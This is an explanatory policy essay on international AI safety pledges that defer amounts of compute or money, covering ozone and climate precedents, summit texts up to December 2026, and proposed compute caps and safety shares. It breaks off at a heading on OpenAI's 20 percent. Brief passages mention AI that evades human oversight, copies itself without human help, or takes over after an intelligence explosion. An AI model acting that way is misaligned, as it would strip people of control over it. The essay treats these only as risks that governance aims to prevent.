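# International commitments on AI compute and safety spending that leave the amounts for later

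## Agreeing the principle first and the amount later

A staged pledge is an agreement that fixes a principle now and leaves the amount, or the rules for counting it, to a later decision. Governments have made such pledges on the ozone layer and climate change. In some AI safety commitments, states or companies likewise agree that safety deserves enough resources but postpone deciding how much is enough. The resource is usually money or compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Engineers count compute in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in FLOP (single floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). They measure the size of a training run by the total FLOP used to train the model.

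### What makes a pledge staged

The general duty that the parties accept at signing is the headline principle. Leaving for later the number that gives the duty its content is deferred quantification. A pledge is staged only if the parties also set up some way of arriving at the number, and the job of proposing it commonly goes to an expert process: a technical panel, a working group or a secretariat. Take a clause invented for illustration:

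"Each party shall devote an adequate share of its AI compute to safety."

If ten states sign that sentence and nothing else, they have made a vague promise. Nobody is responsible for deciding what "adequate" means, so the question can stay open for decades without anyone breaking a commitment. If they also agree that a technical panel will propose a percentage within a year and that a conference of the parties will vote on it, the sentence becomes the headline principle of a staged pledge.

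If the parties had written "ten percent of all AI compute, every year from 2028", they would have made a numerical pledge, and later disputes would mostly be about who had met it. Some could still be about what counts toward the ten percent. If parties agree on ten percent and ask a panel to define "safety", their pledge is numerical in its amount but staged in its counting rule, the rule that says which compute or spending counts.

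A staged pledge is harder to distinguish from a fixed number that a delegated body may adjust, because later decisions matter in both. The difference is whether a number applies from the first day. Suppose the parties write ten percent into the text and let a council move it anywhere between eight and fifteen. If the council never meets, ten percent stands, whereas a staged pledge whose panel never reports leaves the parties with only the word "adequate". Treaty bodies with delegated powers are fairly common. The lawyer Germelmann describes environmental treaties whose members let their conferences make a kind of secondary legislation, and *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes regimes that continually revise their own rules. Either description could fit a staged pledge or an adjustable number.

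### Where the practice comes from

Treaty lawyers call this method the framework convention and protocol approach. According to Taylor and Bettcher's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the framework convention typically establishes a consensus about the facts, broad standards and a set of institutions, while protocols usually contain the more specific commitments. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is the standard example. Article 2, as given in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the treaty, *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" against harmful changes to the ozone layer, according to their means and capabilities, but sets no quantities. The delegates in Vienna also had a draft protocol on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that can deplete ozone, but the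 expert group responsible for it had not finished, so the delegates adopted the convention without it. In a resolution in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), they asked the head of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, to convene a working group to continue work on the draft, and authorised him to call a diplomatic conference on it "if possible in 1987". The Montreal Protocol followed that year.

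Governments also agreed the principle before the amount on climate change. The objective of the United Nations (1992) climate convention is to stabilise greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but the convention gives no figure for that level. Binding national targets came five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol. According to a United Nations history of the tobacco treaty, the World Health Organization then borrowed this model for tobacco, with protocols to follow on specific issues. *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*, from the American Society of International Law, lists advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability among those issues.

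### The blanks that negotiators leave

A pledge about resources can leave open the amount, the base, the counting rule, burden sharing and the date. The invented clause leaves all five open, and each gap lets a party make a different claim. Suppose a party uses 1,000 units of compute in a year: 600 to answer users' requests, 250 to train new models and 150 to run research experiments, including 30 for safety research.

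- With no amount, the party can call whatever it already does adequate. So can a rival that spends a tenth as much, and neither has contradicted the text.
- The base is the quantity of which the parties take the percentage. Measured against all its compute, the party devotes 3 percent to safety; measured against research compute only, it devotes 20 percent. It will naturally report the second figure. The choice matters as much once an amount exists, since ten percent means 100 units on the wider base and 15 on the narrower one.
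- With no counting rule, the party can enlarge its safety compute without running one new experiment. Say that 50 of the units serving users go to filters that screen out dangerous requests, and that 20 of the training units go to teaching models to refuse them. By counting both, the party moves from 30 units to 100, and from 3 percent of all compute to 10. Its argument would not be absurd either, because filters do make a system safer.
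- Burden sharing is the division of a collective amount among the parties. The clause applies to "each party", which sounds like an equal rule, but an adequate share need not be the same share for everyone. A state with few chips can claim that the danger comes from the largest developers and that its own adequate share is close to zero. A state with many can answer that its 1 percent already exceeds everyone else's total.
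- With no date, a party can accept the duty in full and postpone it until its next data centre opens, or promise to meet it on average over ten years.

These gaps affect one another. A government that does not yet know the base cannot tell how much compute ten percent would commit it to, and one that expects a loose counting rule can agree to a higher percentage. Agreement on the percentage alone may therefore leave it unclear how much compute anyone will move.

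### The rules for filling them

Staged pledges also differ in their procedure, and a gap there can do as much damage as a missing number.

A clause that leaves the amount for later needs to name who will propose it. Otherwise each party can propose its own definition of "adequate" and reject the others, or wait and claim that no proposal has reached it. If a panel makes the proposal, its membership also matters. Under Article 9 of the climate convention, the members of the advisory body for science and technology are government representatives with expertise in the field, so they also answer to the states that will pay for what they recommend.

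The parties then need a voting rule for setting the amount. If the rule is unanimity, any party that dislikes the proposed amount can block it and then accurately say that the parties have agreed on nothing. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer does not require unanimity to change its own text. Article 9 tells the parties to seek consensus first and, as a last resort, to adopt an amendment by three-fourths of those present and voting, which excludes abstentions. The amendment binds only the states that accept it, and only after three-fourths of the parties have done so. Under Article 10, the parties adopt annexes by the same vote, but an annex binds every party that has not objected in writing after six months. Annexes may cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters.

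Under the invented clause, a reluctant state could escape the panel's percentage by doing nothing if it came as an amendment, but would have to object openly if it came as an annex. The parties would probably fight over whether a share of compute is a technical matter, though a counting rule has a better claim to be one.

Negotiators sometimes defer the voting rule too. Article 8 of the Vienna Convention requires six months' notice of a proposed protocol but doesn't specify the majority needed to adopt it. Article 7 of the climate convention left decision procedures, including any special majorities, to the first meeting of its parties.

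Some deadlines are firmer than others. Nobody could breach a target of "if possible in 1987", whereas the parties to the climate convention agreed at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, to adopt binding targets by their third, which met in Kyoto in December 1997. If a clause has no deadline, a party can keep saying indefinitely that the work is in progress.

The last rule sets what applies if the deadline passes without agreement. The parties can write in a default amount that applies until they settle on another, or a floor below which the later amount may not fall. The delegates in 1985 did neither. Their resolution urged states to control CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" until a protocol was in force, but set no amount. Without a default, a party that prefers no number loses nothing by holding out. If the default were, say, 5 percent of all compute, a party using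 3 percent would have to find another 2 percent of its compute for as long as the talks failed, which would give it some reason to want them to succeed.

### Reasons for deferring, and reasons against

Negotiators give four main reasons for leaving the amount until later, the most common of which is uncertainty. In the preamble to the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, the parties note many uncertainties about the timing, magnitude and regional pattern of climate change, and recognise that policy works best when governments re-evaluate it in the light of new findings. An AI negotiator could similarly argue that nobody yet knows how much compute safety researchers can put to good use, so a figure chosen today would be a guess.

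Another argument for agreeing the principle first is speed. According to the United Nations University, governments negotiated the climate convention in 15 months, which is quick for a treaty open to every state, but that covered only the principle, and they did not agree binding targets until the end of 1997. Opinions differ on how much the framework form itself helps. Eurodad, a campaign network, says in its explainer *What is a framework convention?* that framework conventions are more flexible than other treaties. In *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, Matz-Lück (2009) sees advantages over piecemeal treaties, but points out that framework conventions and protocols fall under the same law of treaties as any other treaty and are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible.

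Leaving the amount for later may also widen participation, because a state that would refuse a number may still sign a principle. It then takes part in the meetings and reporting that are supposed to produce the number. The parties do not have to build new institutions for the second stage. In a 1996 paper for the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol, for example, the UNFCCC secretariat suggested that a protocol could use the convention's existing secretariat, subsidiary bodies and review process.

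Sometimes negotiators cannot agree on amounts. Taylor and Bettcher write that parties add protocols when the science improves or when "political consensus for concrete action develops". On this view, deferral keeps a dispute over amounts from blocking what the parties do agree on.

Critics reply that deferral rewards delay, and the climate talks offer some evidence for this. Alexander Thompson's *Rational design in motion* (2010) follows the talks from 1995 to 2001 through meeting reports, government papers and interviews with participants. It finds that uncertainty was real and that governments designed the Kyoto Protocol to cope with it, but that some also used it tactically. At the first drafting session, in August 1995, Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more time to gather information before negotiations began, and Iran and Kuwait joined it in making similar arguments at the next session.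 The small island states answered that uncertainty did not justify "an open season" for information gathering. As a binding treaty came closer, oil exporters, Brazil, the United States and Japan became more inclined to stress uncertainty about impacts and costs.

One objection to leaving the amount for later is that the parties with the most to lose use the second stage to weaken what they accepted in the first. Thompson's account of Kyoto gives this some support. The protocol left vague how far a state could meet its target by paying for emission cuts abroad. Thompson attributes much of the earlier design to uncertainty, but he attributes the extra flexibility that states won after 1997 to distributive self-interest and bargaining power. His study covers only one regime, and we cannot tell from it whether the same states would have accepted stricter rules if the parties had insisted on settling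 everything at the start.

The remaining objection is that nobody can prove a breach. A government accused of breaking the invented clause could reply that it considers its share adequate, and its accusers would have no figure to prove otherwise. This is a strong argument against the headline principle alone, but a weaker one against a whole agreement. Article 5 of the Vienna Convention obliges parties to report the measures they have taken. A state that sent no report could be in clear breach, even in the years when the treaty had no limit on CFCs.

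Much of the disagreement over deferral is about what would have happened without it, which neither side can observe. Defenders usually compare a staged pledge with no agreement at all, while critics compare it with an agreement that sets a number at signing. A vague duty with a working panel looks like progress if negotiations would otherwise have collapsed, but the parties have given something up if they could have settled on a modest figure that same week.

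The evidence comes from several sources. The texts of existing AI commitments, and the proposals for compute and spending figures, show what their drafters have left undecided. Contract law and economic models address what happens when people commit before they know the price. Laboratory experiments let researchers change one rule at a time and see how groups respond, though with far less at stake than a government has. Case histories show governments settling what they had left undecided, or failing to. They cover the fund that helps poorer countries give up ozone-depleting substances, bank capital rules, climate finance, and agreements on health, oceans and biodiversity. Statistical studies of numerical spending pledges test whether agreeing on a number changes what the parties spend.

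## What international AI commitments fix and what they leave open

Most of the gaps in the invented clause appear in the joint texts on AI that governments, AI companies and scientists have issued since November 2023. None of the twelve texts in the table below sets a sum of money or a share of compute for safety. They more often specify who will meet, who will publish something and, occasionally, by when.

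### The texts and their signatories

Four summits produced most of the earlier texts. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union set out shared concerns about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Six months later, in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted voluntary commitments, which the AGORA database of AI governance documents reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed a statement there, without China, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

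The February 2025 Paris summit ended with a general statement that the United States and the UK did not join. The statement is in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, as did China. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* (2026) gives the wording and counts 88 countries and organisations, which Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put at 91. Outside the summits, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of scientists, met in Venice in September 2024 and called on states to fund safety research jointly. Their statement is in AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024).

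Several more followed within eleven weeks in autumn 2026. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for serious incidents. On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord with President Trump. On 9 November six states, ten companies and four non-governmental organisations signed a call for AI safety that President Macron of France had arranged. The San Francisco Declaration, on the security of AI supply chains, came a few days later. That same week, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached an understanding in Shenzhen on AI in military decisions. On 4 December King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles, which AI companies had helped to draft.

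| Text | Principle | Amount, base and counting rule | Who fills the gap | By when | What applies otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier developers bear a special responsibility for safety; states support a research network | None | Governments, at later summits and in existing forums | Next meeting in 2024 | National policies |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Keep severe risks below set thresholds, with "sufficient resources" | None for resources; each company chooses how to measure risk | Each company | Framework due by the Paris summit; no date for resources | No rule for a missing framework; no deployment if risks stay above the thresholds |
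| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Governments should share thresholds for severe risk | None reported | The signatory governments | Before the Paris summit, as an aim | None reported |
| Venice scientists' statement, 2024 | Pay for independent safety and verification research through global funds | "Significant fraction" of global AI research and development spending; no counting rule | States, philanthropists, companies and experts | No date | None |
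| Paris summit statement, 2025 | AI should be safe and open, and narrow digital divides | None | Later summits, a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel | No date | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Wide access to AI; secure and trusted systems | None | Voluntary platforms | No date | None |
| US-China dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Discuss risks; warn each other of incidents | No agreed list of incidents | Officials of both states | Next meeting by November 2026 | Direct contact between senior officials |
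| White House Accord, September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | None reported | The companies, in regular meetings | None reported | The four layers, as each company builds them |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Independent evaluation, incident warnings, clear responsibilities | None reported | The signatories | No timetable | None reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Protect AI supply chains | None reported | The signatories | None reported | None reported |
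| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | No definition of "major" operations or of involvement | Nobody named | No date | No written text |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | None reported | States, for the absolute limits | None reported | Voluntary support |

### What "sufficient resources" asks of a company

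The Seoul company commitments come closest to the invented clause. In paragraph VI, the companies commit to assigning "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out the five paragraphs before it. Those paragraphs cover assessing risks, setting thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explaining how to stay below them, deciding in advance what to do if a model reaches one, and continually investing in the ability to do all this. "Sufficient" therefore means enough for those tasks, whereas "adequate" in the invented clause had no such meaning.

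A duty to provide sufficient resources rises with the danger, whereas a fixed percentage would require too much of a company whose models are far from dangerous and perhaps too little of the one with the most capable model. But each company also decides which risks are intolerable, and so how much work the duty requires. Suppose one company treats as intolerable any model that gives a beginner useful help towards a biological weapon, and another draws the line only at a model that could run the whole project by itself. If both build a model that can help the beginner but cannot run the project, only the first company has to add filters, monitoring and security before releasing it. The second can devote almost nothing to the same danger and still claim that its resources are sufficient.

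Paragraph VI also does little to define which work counts toward the duty to provide resources. The filters and refusal training in the earlier example are risk mitigations, so they plainly count. The safety research is harder to place. Work on testing models for dangerous abilities would count, but a study of how to control systems that nobody has built yet might fall outside the five paragraphs, unless a company treats it as part of its continuing investment. A company could therefore satisfy the duty mostly with the safeguards it needs to sell its products, although the companies separately promise to "prioritize research on societal risks".

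Outsiders would struggle to check any of this. Paragraph VII requires the companies to be open about how they carry out the commitments, but lets them withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company could plausibly argue that this exception covers how it divides compute between research, training and customers. It should still give more detail to "trusted actors", including its home government, as appropriate. That government might then learn the figures while the public and the other states at the summit did not.

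Governments promised less about their own resources. At Bletchley they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to develop "relevant public sector capability", but they set no budget and assigned no body to propose one. In the terms used earlier, this is a vague promise with another meeting attached. The Venice scientists asked states to "sufficiently resource" their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, and called for a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds to pay for independent research. Verification here means techniques that would let a state check a developer's safety claims, and later perhaps another state's.

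The scientists' statement is the only text in the table that names a base for a spending share. The funds "should scale to a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures", which rules out narrower bases a government might prefer, such as public research budgets. Governments did not write the statement, so nobody has to accept this base. If the world spent 200 billion dollars a year on AI research and development, 1 percent would yield 2 billion and 10 percent would yield 20 billion, and someone could call either fraction significant. The statement also leaves unclear whether building data centres counts as research and development, and who should pay. In one passage, the scientists ask states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to enable the research through the funds. In another, they ask for money from "a wide range of governments and philanthropists" so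 that the work stays independent, and leave out companies, which do much of the spending in the base.

### Thresholds after Seoul

Thresholds had a better chance of becoming definite than resources did, because the Seoul summit set up two processes for defining them, both due by the Paris summit. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks with their own thresholds. Ministers intended to develop proposals for shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or that can evade human oversight.

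The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but most of the statement concerns access, energy, jobs and development. Officials may have continued the work on thresholds elsewhere. Like the delegates in Vienna in 1985, the ministers had set themselves an aim with no penalty or default if they missed it, but this time the final text of the meeting they were working towards contained no result. The American and British governments, which had backed the ministers' statement, did not join the Paris statement.

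The lack of shared thresholds among governments also weakened the companies' commitments. Under paragraph II, a company's thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. Because the ministers had not agreed on a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, each company could start from its own judgement, with input from its government "as appropriate".

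Under the Seoul text, companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". They may still define thresholds by what a model is able to do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture of these. One company could commit to a limit on the probability of a mass-casualty event and another to a list of tasks that its model must not be able to perform. Both thresholds could be assessed, but nobody could say which was stricter without converting one into the other.

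A company may also revise its approach. The signatories reserved that right, saying that the science is still developing, and promised to publish any change with their reasons. This is sensible when a company has found a better test, but it also lets a company loosen a threshold it finds inconvenient, because the text sets no minimum standard for revised frameworks and gives no outside body a say. The strongest promise in the commitments, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be brought below the thresholds, therefore depends on thresholds that the company can change if it explains why.

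Membership still grew. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, and the reference site Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20 organisations, including the chip maker Nvidia. Signing required little at that point, because new members agreed to write their own thresholds, though they risked the public noticing if they never did.

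The wording of a commitment is poor evidence of whether it changes conduct. At the Bletchley summit, four large developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's safety institute that access by late April 2024. The summit's declaration refers only in general terms to developers' responsibility for testing and evaluation, so it gives no information about this agreement or whether the developers kept it. Conversely, a company may spend heavily on safety for its own reasons without publicly committing to any amount. To find out whether a commitment changed how a company allocates compute, a researcher would need its allocations from before and after the signing, and some way to judge what the company would have done anyway.

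### Audits, hotlines and red lines

The American companies' accord of September 2026 specified more oversight mechanisms than the summit texts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems on their own. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and other executives attended without signing, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

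An auditor needs a standard, but the companies left that for later. They agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, with no reported deadline. In the meantime, the internal team is to check that the controls work "as intended", which in practice means as the company intended. An auditor could honestly certify a minimal set of controls if it did what its designers meant it to do. The accord allows for its measures to become law, but the signatories accepted them whether or not that happens, so the four layers work as a kind of default. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work.

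The November call in Paris gave some tasks to AI developers, some to governments and some to both. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account. Developers committed to report publicly on the known risks of their models, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them, and set up ways to interrupt a model's operation. Governments committed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Together they are to establish a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on an existing network of public testing bodies, and publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in a shared repository.

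This would help parties agree on an amount later, since they can't compare safety spending until they can compare what it achieves. But the French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, 2026), and the signatories only plan to study a new mechanism for international cooperation. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as the signatory states. The UK, Japan and the American treasury secretary took part in the talks, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but are not among the signatories. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris. Others can still sign the call.

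It is unclear what the United States and China have agreed to talk about. When the White House announced the incident channel, it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was not yet operating by mid-November and that the two governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

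The Shenzhen understanding is looser still. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it on television, and VOA found that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. His account varied within one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second, narrower version would leave many decisions to machines. The word "involved" is just as vague, because an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless states define which decisions stay with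 people.

The Dumfries House Principles did address that problem. Their drafters wanted humans to make decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, rather than approve them as a formality, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The companies helped to write the principles and reportedly agreed to them, but none has formally signed, and the text contains no reporting duties or enforcement. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the discussions, says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

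The drafters left the hardest decisions to states. Absolute limits on biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help and attacks on critical systems will need an international agreement, according to the passage in Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who welcomed the principles, similarly said that companies could not go on deciding alone. One possible venue is the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, during the UK's presidency, where the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement. So far only the UK has proposed that date, and nobody has announced a panel to prepare an amount or a method for the agreement.

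The San Francisco Declaration concerns compute more directly than any of these, because it covers the chips, materials and infrastructure that AI depends on. Its ten signatories, including the United States, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, commit to acting together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protecting ports, energy and computer networks. Its purpose is to secure the partners' supply of compute, and its reported aims do not include reserving any of it for safety work.

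### The sums that did appear

The summits did produce some funding figures. At Paris in 2025, Macron launched Current AI, a public-interest foundation, with an initial 400 million dollars from the French government, philanthropists and industry, according to Digi24's *Zeci de țări au semnat, la Paris, acordul pentru o inteligență artificială*, and eleven governments backed the project. It is the closest thing to a public safety fund to come out of these meetings. It aims to widen access to datasets, invest in open-source tools that make AI more transparent, and measure AI's social and environmental effects. A broad definition of safety spending would include the transparency tools, but one limited to severe risks from frontier models might include none of this work. The 400 million also combines public and private money, so it does not show how much governments contributed.

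Building AI attracted far more money. At the same summit, a group of 20 large companies and investors backed a plan to invest 150 billion euros in European AI over five years. Current AI's initial funding, 387 million euros at the exchange rate Digi24 used, is about a quarter of one percent of that. The comparison is rough because one figure is a foundation's first endowment and the other is a private investment plan.

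The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and names no sum. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the country had secured more than 250 billion dollars in infrastructure commitments. Investment totals like this are easier to announce than a shared duty, because each investor chooses its own amount for a project it controls, and no one else's contribution depends on it. But the totals are hard to compare. Fortune's headline put the summit's boost at 200 billion dollars, and because there is no agreed rule for which announcements to count, neither figure can be called wrong.

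## Numbers proposed for AI compute and safety spending, and how they would be measured

Researchers have proposed figures where governments have not set any, and one AI company publicly promised a share of its own compute. Some figures cap the compute that a developer may use to train a single model. Others set a share of a company's compute or research budget, either as a minimum for safety or as a maximum for capabilities compute (compute used to make AI systems more capable).

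### Caps on a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four name a cap on training compute. The others leave the cap open because they concentrate on how inspectors could check compliance, which does not require a figure, but no government could sign one of them as it stands.

The strict caps, above which training would be illegal, range from 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, proposes the lowest cap. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The table below applies each cap to a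 new training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, and leaves out limits on processing speed.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | A new run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Illegal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Legal |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Legal without a licence |
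| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Legal without a licence |

Scher and colleagues propose such a low cap because nobody knows how much training compute would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the cap too high would do enormous harm. Their cap is slightly below the compute used to train several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using models of that size but could not train new ones. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could use 250 times as much compute as DeepSeek did.

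Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps without discussing why they differ, but the licensing thresholds probably explain part of the gap. Miotti and Aguirre would require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP upwards, so a strict regulator could hold developers close to that level even though the cap is a hundred times higher. Al Ramiah and colleagues have no licensing stage, so only their cap would limit the size of a run.

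A limit on processing speed can also make a high cap on total compute harder to reach. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre both propose a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but Miotti and colleagues would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and Aguirre speeds above 10²⁰. If these limits covered the machines used for training, a developer would need 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, to use the full allowance under the first proposal and 116 days under the second. A developer that wanted to finish within a year could use only about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the first proposal.

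The parties would also have to decide which computation counts toward a cap. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train one model, has it write a large amount of text, and then uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a second model on that text. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer complies if only the second run counts, but exceeds the cap if both do, because the total is 1.3 × 10²⁵. Aguirre's accounting method, in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, starts from a model's output and traces the computations that could have changed it. Read literally, this method counts the first training run too. It would require records going back through every earlier model, which is presumably why Aguirre also asks for good approximations.

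### Who may change the cap

A fixed compute cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. In a little over six years, a run of that size would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today, so the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps equals about six years of progress. To hold ability constant, the parties would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in just over four years. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, partly to slow this trend.

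Scher and colleagues expect governments to revise the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. They keep the council small so that few governments have to agree to a change. They call their figures guesses that need further study, and suggest that a real treaty might leave such details out of the main text. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

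The draft's cap of 10²⁴ would apply from the first day, so it is an adjustable number rather than a staged pledge, but there would still be an incentive to stall. If both governments had to approve a lower cap, the one that preferred looser limits could refuse to discuss it while better algorithms made the existing cap less restrictive. If the technical body could lower the cap unless both governments objected, stalling would help the side that wanted a tighter limit. The choice between these rules may matter as much as the starting figure.

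The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose systemic risk. This threshold is not a cap, but the developer of a model above it has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can amend the figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The Vienna Convention has a similar rule for annexes, under which parties that do not object are treated as consenting. Legislators can probably accept such a rule more easily when crossing the threshold means extra duties than when it means a ban.

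Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty that also uses a compute threshold to decide which developers need closer oversight. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause a project whose risks were unacceptable. Setting the threshold wrongly would do less damage under this treaty than under one that bans everything above it. But the parties would still have to agree on what makes a risk unacceptable, and they could not define that in FLOP.

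### Shares for safety and limits on capabilities work

A group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio proposed the best-known spending share in *Science* in 2024. They urged large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. That share is a judgement about priorities, not an estimate of how much money safety researchers could use well. Because it is a share of total spending, including salaries, a company could meet it by hiring many safety researchers and giving them very few chips. A company could also meet it by counting work on ethical use that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

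Compute shares avoid the first problem. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, includes an option with two minimums. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work done transparently, which leaves 5 percent for everything else. Chips that are broken, held in reserve or waiting for installation could use up that 5 percent by themselves, so the drafters would need to say whether idle chips count toward the company's total compute.

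In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capabilities compute directly. In their illustration, a company reduces it from 66 percent of its total compute to 20 percent. In a version posted a day later under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. They also think that a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and that governments should use it to put a more durable policy in place.

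The 15 percent therefore depends on the target of a one-year delay and on a forecast of how much a cut in compute would slow AI progress. An expert panel could revise the percentage if the forecast turned out to be wrong. It would have more trouble revising Bengio's figure of one third, because no calculation connects that figure to a result. Being easier to revise doesn't make 15 percent the better figure, because if progress depends mostly on a few good ideas that need little compute, the cap could cost companies a great deal and delay AI very little.

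### OpenAI's 20 percent

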